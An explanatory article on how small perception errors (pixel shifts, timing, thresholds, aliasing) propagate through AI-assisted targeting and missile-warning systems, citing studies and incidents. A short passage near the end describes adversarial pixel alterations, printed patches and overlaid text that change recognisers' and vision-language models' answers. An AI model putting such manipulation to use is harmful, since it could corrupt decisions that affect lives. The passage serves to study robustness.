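# Small perception errors in AI-assisted targeting and nuclear launch warning

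## From a sensor reading to a decision to fire

Weapons and warning systems depend on sensor measurements. A drone's camera records brightness, a radar times echoes, and a satellite in high orbit detects the heat of a rocket motor. Software turns these readings into a statement such as "rocket launcher at this grid reference" or "missile rising from this field", and a commander, a national leader or the weapon itself acts on it. A perception error occurs when the statement is wrong because the sensor measured badly or the software misinterpreted an accurate measurement. Many such errors start with something small, such as a discrepancy of a few pixels or a fraction of a second, a radar misaligned by less than a degree, or a patch of sunlit cloud.

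The path from sensor to weapon can be short in an ordinary strike, leaving little chance to catch a small perception error, and people have been killed because sensor data were misread. The path to a nuclear launch is longer and involves more sensors and more people, though in 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook reflected sunlight for missiles and alerted the duty officer. Some wrong strikes have other causes. Reporting on the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, points to out-of-date target records, which a better camera would not have corrected.

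### One vehicle on a road

Suppose a drone circles three kilometres from a road and films a truck (the numbers here are invented). Each frame is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds one brightness value per colour or infrared band. The ground sample distance is the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. If that distance is 20 centimetres, a six-metre truck is about 30 pixels long, and a metre-wide tube on its back is five pixels wide.

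Automatic target recognition is the use of software to find and classify military objects in sensor data. In this case, an object detector finds the truck. This kind of software draws a box round each object it finds in an image and names the object's category. Some systems instead pass the contents of the box to a classifier, which assigns an image or part of one to a category. Here the software labels the truck "rocket launcher" with a confidence score of 0.82. The model produces this score along with its answer, but the score need not match how often the model is right. Answers scored 0.82 might be correct 95 per cent of the time, or half the time. The system reports a detection when the score passes a threshold, here 0.80. If the five pixels across the tube had been slightly dimmer, the score might have been 0.79 and the operators would have received no report.

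The tube is also only a stand-in for what makes the truck a target. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls such signs proxy features. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to the enemy's forces, and a uniform is usually a sign that they do. Even in a sharp image, a water tanker carrying a length of pipe could show the proxy without being a launcher. Wolf also includes an earlier legal step, in which people decide which classes of object they may attack.

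Software calculates the map position of a box in an image from the drone's own position, the angle of the camera and the height of the ground. Target location error is the distance between this calculated position and the target's actual position.

Because the truck moves, the system keeps a track, which is a running estimate of one object's position and motion built from successive detections. If the truck passes close to a bus, the software may attach the next detection to the wrong vehicle and label the bus "rocket launcher". If the system loses sight of the truck until the next day, it must also recognize it again. Wolf separates classification (is this a launcher?) from identification (is this the launcher we saw yesterday?). Soldiers who decide when they meet a target usually need to answer only one of these questions, but a system that classifies a target one day and locates it the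 next can get both wrong.

The system then nominates the truck, which means it presents the truck to an officer as a possible target. At the equivalent step, a warning system raises an alarm. The targeting officer looks at a short clip, a label, a score and a map position, and approves or refuses. If the officer approves, a weapon flies to the coordinates or homes in on the truck with its own sensor. A weapon that homes in repeats much of the chain on board, in seconds, and usually with nobody watching.

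### Proposing, firing and warning

Real systems stop at different points along this chain. A decision-support system proposes or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to decide on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists analyses, recommendations and predictions among the outputs. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from example data, has since taken over much of the object recognition in images, but systems still use hand-written rules too. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, merges data from satellites, radars and other sensors. Its learned vision models detect and track vehicles, and the company says the platform sends a notice when the data satisfy a rule the user has set. If a model misidentifies a vehicle,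 that error can therefore trigger a notice even when the rule is correct.

The term "AI targeting" also covers systems that a bad pixel would not affect. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, the system that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza, as scoring people from phone and message records, social media connections and changes of address. Wolf, who relies on press accounts and notes that the facts remain in dispute, writes that the system rated people from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as targets. By these accounts, Lavender compared a score with a threshold, as in the truck example, but the score did not come from a sensor.

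An air-defence system may carry the process through to firing. The American Patriot uses a radar to detect and identify aircraft and missiles, and a control station computes where an interceptor should meet them. Its development began in the 1960s, long before modern machine learning, which weapons of this sort do not need. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) define autonomous weapons by what they do without a person, and describe them as working from target profiles that people programmed in advance. Some newer weapons do use learned models. Wood and colleagues cite a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose makers trained its targeting algorithm on more than 800,000 image frames, equivalent to less than ten hours of continuous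 film.

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot fire until a person approves, while one with a human on the loop fires by itself unless a person stops it. US policy draws the line slightly differently. Its in-the-loop category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves to a target that an operator has already selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). An earlier wording of the same Department of Defense policy allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people when defending crewed sites and vehicles against sudden or massed attack. Supervision provides little control if the supervisor has no real chance to intervene, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) counts weapons supervised this way as out of the loop.

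A single machine can move between these categories. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, which its crew fires in manual mode and which fires by itself in automatic mode. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the US Army later changed its rules so that crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but typically leave ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home on radars) to automatic mode. Under these rules, a computer that mislabels a friendly jet as an anti-radiation missile both marks it as a threat and puts it in the category where a person is least likely to decide whether to fire.

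An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars and command centres that detect a missile attack and report it to people who can order a launch. The system does not fire weapons itself. In the United States, it is part of a nuclear command network of, by some estimates, more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes this network as supporting the President's authority to use nuclear weapons. Early-warning reports matter most under launch on warning, the practice of launching nuclear weapons on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead has landed.

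*Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the United States has retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites. According to the think tank CSIS, their successors can scan a wide territory and fix on one area of concern at the same time, and they send their data to processing centres on the ground. A 1970s design could not have depended on today's learned models, so basic infrared warning does not require such models.

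Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a call for bids from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for AI software that would fuse radar, satellite and intelligence data and issue alerts with confidence scores. The alerts could go to an analyst, to a supervisor on the loop or straight into automated processes. Results should appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The call covers missile defence and space surveillance, and no such system is yet in service. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a commentary, claims that AI is already entering the systems that predict a nuclear launch before it happens.

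### How a small error grows

Most small errors do not change the report. If a shadow lowers the truck's score from 0.95 to 0.92, the report stays the same, because both scores are above the 0.80 threshold. An equal fall from 0.82 to 0.79 changes the report from yes to no. Because small errors change the report only when the score is near the threshold, an average accuracy figure gives little idea of how a system handles borderline cases. The officer at the end of the chain may see only a yes, without the score.

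Distance and speed multiply errors in a smoother way. Suppose the drone's camera points a tenth of a degree away from where the software assumes. At three kilometres that shifts the line of sight by about five metres, and at 30 kilometres by about 52. For timing, the multiplier is speed:

error in position = speed × error in time

A timing error of a tenth of a second misplaces a truck moving at 15 metres per second by 1.5 metres, and a missile moving at 1,500 metres per second by 150 metres. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile because of this kind of error in its clock.

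Designers cannot judge an error rate without knowing how often the system will run, because even rare errors add up. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless vehicle in 1,000, watching a road network with 5,000 vehicles a day, will wrongly nominate about five as targets daily. A warning sensor that looks every ten seconds takes about 3.2 million looks a year, so a one-in-a-million chance of error per look yields roughly three mistaken detections a year.

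### What shrinks it

Averaging over several frames is the easiest way to reduce errors in position. If the errors are random and independent, averaging n measurements reduces the typical error by a factor of √n, so nine frames cut it to a third. Averaging doesn't correct the error from a camera that points a tenth of a degree off, because every frame contains the same shift.

Frames can also vote on what an object is. Suppose that in any one frame the software has a 10 per cent chance of calling a harmless truck a launcher, and a 10 per cent chance of failing to recognise a real one. If the errors in different frames are independent, the choice of voting rule makes a large difference:

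| Rule for reporting a launcher | Harmless truck reported | Real launcher not reported |
|---|---|---|
| One frame is enough, and there is only one | 10% | 10% |
| All three frames must agree | 0.1% | 27% |
| At least two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The two-of-three rule improves both columns because it uses more evidence, but this improvement assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Successive frames of a video look almost alike, so if a pipe on a tanker fools the software in one frame, the same pipe will probably fool it in the next. Three frames then provide little more evidence than one.

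A second sensor of a different type helps more, since a radar and a camera seldom fail for the same reason. Two British airmen died over Iraq on 22 March 2003 when a Patriot battery without such a second source mistook their Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down. According to Brookings, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The electronic exchange by which friendly aircraft identify themselves also failed. Either the wider picture or a working identification exchange might have corrected the radar's label before anyone fired.

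All of these checks take time, as does a closer look. Wolf says more computing time and more pixels on the target could reduce false identifications. Larry Lewis, a military analyst whom Brookings quotes, recommends "tactical patience". An uncrewed aircraft can hold fire or move closer because waiting too long puts only a machine at risk. A crew that believes a missile is seconds away from its own position can't safely do either.

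### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a report of a target or an attack where there is none. A miss is a failure to report one that is there. If the sensor and software stay the same, raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

In Wolf's example, software flags only people who match every feature of a target profile. Of the people it flags, 99 in 100 are real targets, but only half of all real targets match every feature. Out of 1,000 real targets, the software therefore finds 500, and it also flags about five civilians. If it required a match on only nine-tenths of the features, it would find more of the other 500 targets but also flag more civilians. Wolf treats this threshold as a choice the commander must quantify and justify, since the law of war requires every feasible precaution to verify a target and allows military disadvantage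 to be considered in deciding what is feasible.

A false alarm killed the Tornado's crew, but missing a real missile can kill the people an air-defence system is meant to protect. No single setting is always correct, because the right balance between these errors depends on what is in the sky. The Patriot units in Iraq had prepared for heavy missile attack, which favours fast, automatic fire. In the first 30 days, according to the Pentagon advisory panel cited by Brookings, there were nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 friendly aircraft sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each attack.

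## How many pixels it takes to tell what an object is

The pixel counts in the earlier example, about 30 along the truck and five across its tube, depend on the distance to the truck, the focal length of the lens and the pixel pitch, which is the spacing between neighbouring light-sensitive cells on the camera's chip. For a camera that faces the object squarely:

pixels across the object = (object size × focal length) ÷ (distance × pixel pitch)

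Current thermal cameras have a pixel pitch of 12 micrometres, according to *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024). At that pitch, a drone three kilometres from the road needs a 180-millimetre lens to reach a ground sample distance of 20 centimetres. With the same lens at six kilometres, the truck is only 15 pixels long and the tube two or three. A longer lens increases the pixel count but narrows the view. In the braking paper's example, a thermal camera 640 pixels wide puts 20 pixels on a standing pedestrian at 69 metres with a 50-degree view, and at 102 metres with a 32-degree view.

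A longer lens puts more pixels on an object but does not always add detail. *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a US Army report (Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, 2004), shows a tank at increasing distances, magnified to the same size each time. The tank still becomes harder to identify with distance, because light spreads as it passes through the lens opening and blurs fine detail.

Software can also discard pixels after the camera has recorded them. *GeoScope* (2026), a paper on AI models that answer questions about satellite images, gives the example of a car 4.5 metres long, which spans 15 pixels at a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres. If the software shrinks a scene of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels to 2.5 million pixels so that a model can process it whole, the car spans about two pixels.

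### The Johnson criteria

The best-known rule for how much detail a viewer needs dates from 1958. John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, had observers look through image intensifiers (devices that amplify faint light) at scale models of military vehicles and at charts of dark and light bars. He then expressed the difficulty of each task as the number of line pairs (a dark bar plus a light bar) across the target, measured along roughly the smaller of its height and width in the image. The finer the bars an observer can make out, the more line pairs fit across the target.

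*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives Johnson's figures for a 50 per cent chance of success. The last column converts them to pixels at two per line pair, the minimum, because each line in the pair needs its own pixel.

| Task | What the observer can tell | Line pairs | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 2 |
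| Orientation | Which way it is facing | 1.4 ± 0.35 | 3 |
| Recognition | Its class, such as tank or jeep | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 8 |
| Identification | Which model it is | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 13 |

"Identification" here means naming a vehicle's model. Wolf used it to mean confirming that a vehicle is the same one seen yesterday, which may take far more detail.

The sharpest commercial satellite images usually have a ground sample distance of 0.3 to 0.5 metres, according to *A Deep Learning Pipeline for Solid Waste Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (2025). At 0.3 metres, a truck 2.5 metres wide spans about eight pixels, or four line pairs. By Johnson's figures, an observer would recognise it as a truck about half the time and would usually fail to name the model.

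A formula that grew out of later work by Johnson and a colleague gives the chance of success at other levels of detail. If N is the number of line pairs across the target and N₅₀ is the number needed for a 50 per cent chance, then

P = (N/N₅₀)^E ÷ (1 + (N/N₅₀)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N₅₀)

For the 2.5-metre truck, the formula gives these chances:

| Ground sample distance | Pixels across | Detection | Recognition | Identification |
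|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 12.5 | over 99% | 84% | 48% |
| 0.3 m | 8.3 | over 99% | 53% | 21% |
| 0.5 m | 5 | 98% | 19% | 6% |

Across the range of resolutions in commercial satellite images, the observer nearly always sees that something is there, but the chance of recognising a truck falls from about a half to a fifth. These figures are best cases because they assume the lens and the display lose no detail.

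The figures are also less exact than they look. In 1990 a revised model called ACQUIRE lowered the requirement to 3 line pairs for recognition and 6 for identification, and measured the target by the square root of its visible area instead of its smaller side. If the truck is six metres long and seen from directly overhead, that square root is 3.9 metres, or about 6.5 line pairs at 0.3 metres per pixel. That is just enough to identify the truck in a picture that was too coarse under Johnson's rule.

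Johnson meant his numbers as a rough guide for his own branch of the Army. Later experiments, which Sjaardema and colleagues review, found large differences between scenes and between people. In one experiment, detection required 0.5 line pairs against a plain background and 2.5 against a cluttered one. Across eight tests with visible-light images, the number needed for detection ranged from 0.72 to 11.7. When observers identified aircraft, the share of correct answers varied by as much as 60 per cent depending on the viewing angle.

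The part that distinguishes a target may also be much smaller than the whole target. Tanks became harder to tell apart when experimenters removed their fuel drums and their raised radars. At 0.3 metres per pixel, the truck has eight pixels across its body but only about three across the tube that makes it look like a launcher.

### Why the US Army replaced them

The Johnson criteria rest on a single measurement, the finest bars an observer can see through the camera at the target's average contrast. Two cameras can share that limit and still differ in how clearly they show everything coarser. In a digital camera, pixel spacing largely sets the limit, so the measurement provides little information about blur or contrast. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs add that the criteria give overly optimistic predictions for noisy images and cannot predict how much sharpening edges in software helps. *New metric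 for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004), a journal article on the same work, calls the criteria "fundamentally flawed".

The Army's replacement, the Targeting Task Performance metric, takes in bars of every width. For each width, it compares the target's contrast with the faintest contrast that a person could see through that camera and display. It then adds up the results:

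V = (√A ÷ R) × ∫ √(C ÷ T(ξ)) dξ

A is the target's visible area, R its distance and C its contrast with the background. T(ξ) is the lowest contrast at which the observer can see bars of fineness ξ, and the sum covers all the bars that the observer can see at the target's contrast. The total, V, replaces Johnson's N, and a similar curve converts it into a probability. Unlike N, V is higher for a camera that shows broad shapes more clearly, even if its finest visible bars are no finer than another camera's.

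The metric has no universal table of requirements, so experimenters have to measure V₅₀, the value needed for a 50 per cent chance, for each combination of camera, scene and set of targets. The Army also had older data on how hard it is to search different terrain, all in Johnson's units. *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric* addresses how to convert those data to this metric.

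Vollmerhausen and Jacobs stress that such models predict how well an observer can pick one target out of a known set. If the set contains launchers and tanks but no water tankers, a high predicted score does not reflect how often an observer would mistake a tanker with a pipe for a launcher.

### People and software need different amounts of detail

The old criteria and the new metric both describe how well a person can identify an object on a display, and T(ξ) includes the limits of the human eye. Neither accounts for how software differs from a human viewer. Software reads the brightness values directly, so it can use differences too faint for a person to see. But it can also rely on accidental patterns in its training images, and its answer may change when the image shifts by one pixel.

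*YOLOatr* (2025) describes an object detector for thermal images that recognised vehicles with up to 99.6 per cent accuracy at distances of up to 5,000 metres, a task the paper calls prohibitive for human vision. That result comes from one collection of images, so it doesn't show how well the software would work with unfamiliar vehicles or backgrounds. According to the car-braking paper, a typical neural network needs a pedestrian to be about 20 pixels tall to detect one with high confidence. Johnson's figure was two pixels for a 50 per cent chance of detection. Software has no general equivalent of his table, because the number of pixels it needs depends heavily on its training.

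Engineers have often designed cameras around what people can interpret. *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) instead passes overhead photographs through a simulated sensor and measures how well neural networks recognise the resulting images. This test is more relevant to a system in which software makes the first selection.

### Small drones and two cameras

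A defence against small drones has to work with very few pixels, and at long range a drone and a bird can look much the same. *AVID* (Raghavan, Rao and Sethu Selvi, 2026), a benchmark from October, provides 32,040 pairs of frames for studying the problem, each pair from a visible-light camera and an infrared camera on the ground. The frames are 320 by 256 pixels, come from 115 videos and contain 35,952 labelled targets, of which 15,471 are birds and 20,481 are drones. A target's size in the benchmark is the side of a square with the same area as the box around it, and 68.1 per cent of the targets are 8 to 16 pixels across by this measure.

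The second camera helps only if the software matches the right parts of the two images. The cameras have separate lenses, so the same drone can appear at different positions in the two frames. Raghavan and colleagues estimated this offset in a sample of 300 pairs. They slid one image over the other, up to 12 pixels in each direction, and kept the position where the brightness patterns matched best. The best match was no shift for 46.0 per cent of the pairs and a shift of more than five pixels for 32.3 per cent.

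Five pixels is half the width of a 10-pixel drone and a tenth of the width of a 50-pixel one. The benchmark therefore divides the shift by the size of the target:

ρ = displacement between the images ÷ typical target size in that frame

Labels matched in 264 of the 300 pairs. Among these, the shift exceeded half a target in 26.1 per cent and a whole target in 16.3 per cent, or about 43 pairs. If software overlays the two frames of such a pair without correcting the shift, the drone in the first frame falls mostly or entirely on empty sky in the second. A rule that required both cameras to detect a drone in the same place could then miss a real one.

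The method finds only one whole-pixel shift for the entire frame, so it cannot account for near objects shifting more than distant ones. It also underestimates any shift beyond its search range. The sample may differ from the rest of the benchmark.

Raghavan and colleagues also estimated how much birds and drones overlap in appearance. They cut out each labelled target, reduced each camera's cut-out to eight numbers and fitted one bell-shaped distribution to the birds and another to the drones. They used these distributions to calculate an upper limit on the error rate in telling birds from drones. For targets 12 to 16 pixels across, the limit was 0.148 for visible light, 0.198 for infrared and 0.046 for the two combined.

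The paper warns that these class-overlap figures don't measure detector accuracy, because the calculation starts with the target's position already known, whereas a detector must first find the target in the frame. The limits also depend on how well the bell curves fit the data, and the combined limit is lower partly because it uses 16 numbers instead of eight. With four numbers from each camera, the limit is 0.140, barely better than visible light alone. Listing the eight visible-light numbers twice lowers their limit to 0.127, even though the repetition adds no information.

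The same method gives a first idea of how much misalignment and noise matter. When the researchers added random shifts of up to 12 pixels along each axis, the combined limit rose from 0.037 to 0.054, and 84.4 per cent of the advantage over the better single camera remained. That loss is modest, but a real detector might lose more because it has to find and match the targets itself. Heavy speckle noise had a larger effect, raising the limit for visible light from 0.148 to 0.375 and for infrared from 0.162 to 0.222.

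### A single hot pixel

A boat near the horizon may cover only one or a few pixels of an infrared image. The simplest way to find it is to look for the hottest pixel. But random noise in one cell of the sensor chip, or sun glint off a wave, can look hotter than a distant boat, and a single pixel has no shape that would reveal the mistake.

One remedy is to look for the hottest group of adjacent pixels. Suppose a boat covers a square of two by two pixels, each 4 units brighter than the sea, and a glint makes one pixel elsewhere 12 units brighter (the numbers are invented). Typical random noise is 1 unit per pixel. Averaging over squares of different sizes gives:

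| Square | Boat | Glint | Typical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 × 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0.33 |

The software picks the glint when it uses single pixels and the boat when it uses two-by-two squares, which raise the boat's signal from four times the noise to eight. Larger squares include cold sea around the boat, which lowers the ratio to about five.

van Rheenen and Thomassen (2020), in *Detection*, a Norwegian study, found this rise and fall in infrared recordings of a small vessel sailing away until it disappeared. As they enlarged the square from a single pixel, the distance at which they could still detect the vessel first increased and then decreased. A simple model, which combined synthetic images of a receding target with Johnson's detection criterion, supported the result.

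No one size of square suits every distance, because the boat's image shrinks as the boat moves away. Averaging also fails when a glint is bright enough. If the glint in the example were brighter than 16 units, its average would be higher than the boat's even in two-by-two squares. A stricter rule requires every pixel in the square to pass a threshold. This rejects any single-pixel glint but also misses a boat that covers only one pixel. Neither rule helps against a reflection that covers several adjacent pixels, as sunlight reflected off clouds can when seen from a satellite.

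## Why image-recognition software changes its answer after a small change in the image

The glint in the boat example put a false signal into the image. Recognition software can also give different answers to two images that look identical to a person. If the drone's camera turns very slightly and the truck moves one pixel to the left in the image, its launcher score may drop below the threshold, even though the truck has not changed. The main cause is that the software discards most of the positions in an image as it works, and a small shift changes which ones it keeps.

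### How a one-pixel shift changes what a network receives

A convolutional neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input to map where patterns such as edges and corners occur. Training sets the filters using example images.

Sliding a filter causes no trouble by itself, because if the truck moves one pixel, the filter's response moves one pixel too. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, call this property equivariance and distinguish it from invariance, which means that the output stays the same wherever the object is. A classifier should be invariant, because its label for the truck should not depend on where the truck is in the frame, but an object detector should be equivariant so that its box moves with the truck.

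The trouble starts when the network shrinks its maps, which most networks do several times to save computation. One common method, max pooling, divides a map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. Suppose one row of a map crosses a striped surface (the numbers are invented), and the network keeps the larger value of each pair:

| Image | Row of the map | After pooling |
|---|---|---|
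| Original | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Shifted by one pixel | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 |

In the original image, later layers receive stripes. After the shift they receive a plain bar.

This effect is called aliasing. When samples are too far apart, a fine pattern disappears or is recorded as a different pattern. A system needs more than two samples per repeat to record a repeating pattern reliably. The stripes above repeat every four pixels, and pooling keeps one value for every two pixels. That gives exactly two samples per repeat, so the result depends on where the pooling blocks fall.

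A shift of two pixels would have done no harm, because the blocks would have lined up with the stripes as before. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that sensitivity rose and fell in this regular way in their own networks. A network that halves its maps five times keeps one position in 32 in each direction, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels line up exactly. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) traces the inconsistency to the same sampling faults, which also arise when a filter moves more than one pixel at a time.

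In some older networks, the last layers also give each position in the map its own weight, so the same edge counts differently on the left of the frame than on the right. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced these layers in one such network, VGG-16, with a step that averages each map over the whole image. This reduced the average relative loss under shifts from 0.09 to 0.05. Some loss remained because averaging can't restore detail that pooling has already destroyed.

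### Why vision transformers have a similar problem

A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches that do not overlap. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 196 patches. The transformer converts each patch into a list of numbers and then compares the patches with one another.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025) point out in *Alias-Free ViT* that cutting an image into patches is mathematically the same as sliding a filter across it in jumps as wide as a patch. A 16-pixel jump skips far more positions than pooling in pairs does. If the image shifts by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other. The launcher's tube, five pixels wide, might lie inside one patch before the shift and straddle two after it.

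Most vision transformers also add a code to each patch for its position in the image. Even a shift of exactly 16 pixels changes the numbers, because the same piece of the truck now has a different code.

### One-pixel tests of classifiers

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how often small shifts in an image change a classifier's output. They cropped photographs of 256 by 256 pixels to 224 by 224 and then moved the crop by one pixel. One column of pixels left the picture and a new one entered on the other side, as happens when a camera turns slightly. The 1,000 photographs came from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and the object stayed in view in every crop.

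Consistency measures the chance that a random shift leaves the output unchanged, while adversarial robustness measures the share of images whose output stays the same under every allowed shift.

They applied both measures to the label and to the model's internal representation of the image, a list of typically 512 to 2,048 numbers that other software can use. To test the representation, they used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 in the same category, then checked whether the shifted image led to the same picture.

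The table gives the percentage of outputs that a one-pixel shift left unchanged:

| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Representation, random shift | Representation, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |
| AFC | 99.1 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 89.8 |

DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, was the most accurate of the four models and the second steadiest, after AFC, a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing. Although OpenCLIP's developers trained it on two billion pairs of images and text, its labels were no steadier than those of ResNet-50, a much older convolutional network. These results are from 2024 and do not cover models released since.

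An image can shift by one pixel in eight directions, counting diagonals. If each shift had an independent 2.4 per cent chance of changing DINOv2's label, about 18 per cent of images would get a different label under at least one shift. The measured figure was about 6.5 per cent, so the changes cluster in a minority of images. Not all of those images have two labels that are nearly tied. In one photograph, DINOv2's probability for the correct label, "golf ball", changed drastically as the crop moved sideways by a few pixels.

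The 62.4 per cent figure for DINOv2's representation is much worse than the figures for its label, partly because the test is strict. If two photographs of golf balls are almost equally similar to a third, a trivial change in the numbers can swap their similarity ranking. The result matters most for a system that compares representations to determine whether today's launcher is the same one detected yesterday.

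Larger shifts had a greater effect. With shifts of up to nine pixels, DINOv2's label stayed the same in 95.9 per cent of cases under a random shift and 84.2 per cent under the worst shift. Its representation remained stable under the worst shift in only 26.9 per cent of cases.

### Object detectors

A detector can fail in more ways than a classifier because it must also detect whether an object is present and locate it with a box. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, tested three detectors by placing each image on a slightly larger black background in four positions, at most one pixel apart. The whole image stayed in the frame each time, so only its position changed.

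Manfredi and Wang scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or draws false boxes. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. For each image, they picked the position that raised the overall score most and the one that lowered it most. They ran the test on everyday photographs and on DOTA, a collection of aerial images with 15 categories of object.

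| Detector | Photographs, worst to best | Gap | Aerial images, worst to best | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 53.9 to 59.0 | 5.1 | 55.7 to 60.5 | 4.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.7 to 62.1 | 6.4 | 57.4 to 63.2 | 5.8 |
| CenterNet | 49.2 to 57.3 | 8.1 | 54.4 to 60.2 | 5.8 |

Shifting one photograph by no more than a pixel changed a label from elephant to cow. The gaps between the best and worst scores exaggerate what a user would notice, because no real camera would capture every image at its worst position, and the ordinary score is about midway between the two. But the gaps are as large as the differences between the three detectors, so a published ranking could depend on how the images happened to be positioned.

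People usually photograph an object in the middle of the frame with the sky at the top, so a network can learn to use position as a clue. Manfredi and Wang tested whether this explains the gaps by using the aerial images, which have no such arrangement. The gaps were somewhat smaller on these images but did not disappear, which suggests that photographers' habits are a minor cause.

*ContextShift* (2026) tested five detectors by changing the objects in an image instead of shifting the whole image. Shrinking the objects raised the number of misses per image by 106 per cent on average, while false alarms stayed comparatively stable. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the detectors formed fewer candidate boxes. In a targeting system, an object missed in this way would never appear on the list, so an officer would have no wrong label to question.

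### Models that answer questions about images

Vision-language models take an image and a written question and reply in words. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked such models the same question about slightly altered images. When they asked one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, shifting the picture by two pixels changed the answer from yes to no. The probability the model gave its answer swung widely as the picture moved, so the change was not just a small move across 50 per cent.

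They also tested two commercial models, both since superseded, on 560 images. Sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels changed GPT-4o's answer in 8 per cent of trials and Gemini 2.0 Flash's in 7 per cent. Because they tried several shifts on each image, the share of images with at least one changed answer was higher, at 19 and 17 per cent. The shifts were cyclic, so pixels pushed off one side reappeared on the other. A real camera never does this, and the resulting seam may account for some of the changes.

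Many things besides position vary between two looks at the same object. *PARC* (2025), a study of 22 vision-language models, found that lighting changes were among the most damaging image variations it tested. A drone that films a road at noon and again at dusk will record a much larger change in light than any in these shift tests.

### Deliberate changes

The worst-shift measure already covers a weak opponent, who can choose how to shift an image but can't alter its contents. Someone who can alter individual pixels has far more choices. In the laboratory, researchers have altered pixels to make recognition software mislabel aerial photographs and radar images, sometimes with changes too faint for a person to notice. Visible changes can work too. When Rosenfeld and colleagues laid short lines of text over photographs, at least one altered version changed GPT-4o's answer for 92 per cent of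 the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 41 per cent.

An alteration that changes a model's answer on a stored image may fail in the field. In a laboratory, the model receives the altered file exactly as the researcher left it. The image of a printed patch on a vehicle depends on the air, lens and sensor, the weather and light, and a distance and angle that the patch's maker does not control. When each pixel covers a large area of ground, the camera does not record the patch's fine detail. A physical patch can still work, but success on a stored image is poor evidence of how often it will. An opponent may also have simpler options, such as covering the vehicle.

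### A recogniser that was confident and wrong

Unfamiliar conditions can do more harm than a one-pixel shift, and the confidence score may not reflect this. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described the best-known military example. Defense One first reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Sweep* picked up the report on 13 December 2021.

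According to Simpson, an experimental target recogniser first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with an oblique view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. In the second case it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence implied 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

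The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once in what Defense One calls "a subtle tweak", so the test does not show which of them mattered most, or that a small change in the pixels can cut accuracy to 25 per cent. The figures come from an official's spoken summary, with no count of the images they are based on. The test is better evidence of overconfidence, because the software estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent while it was wrong three times in four.

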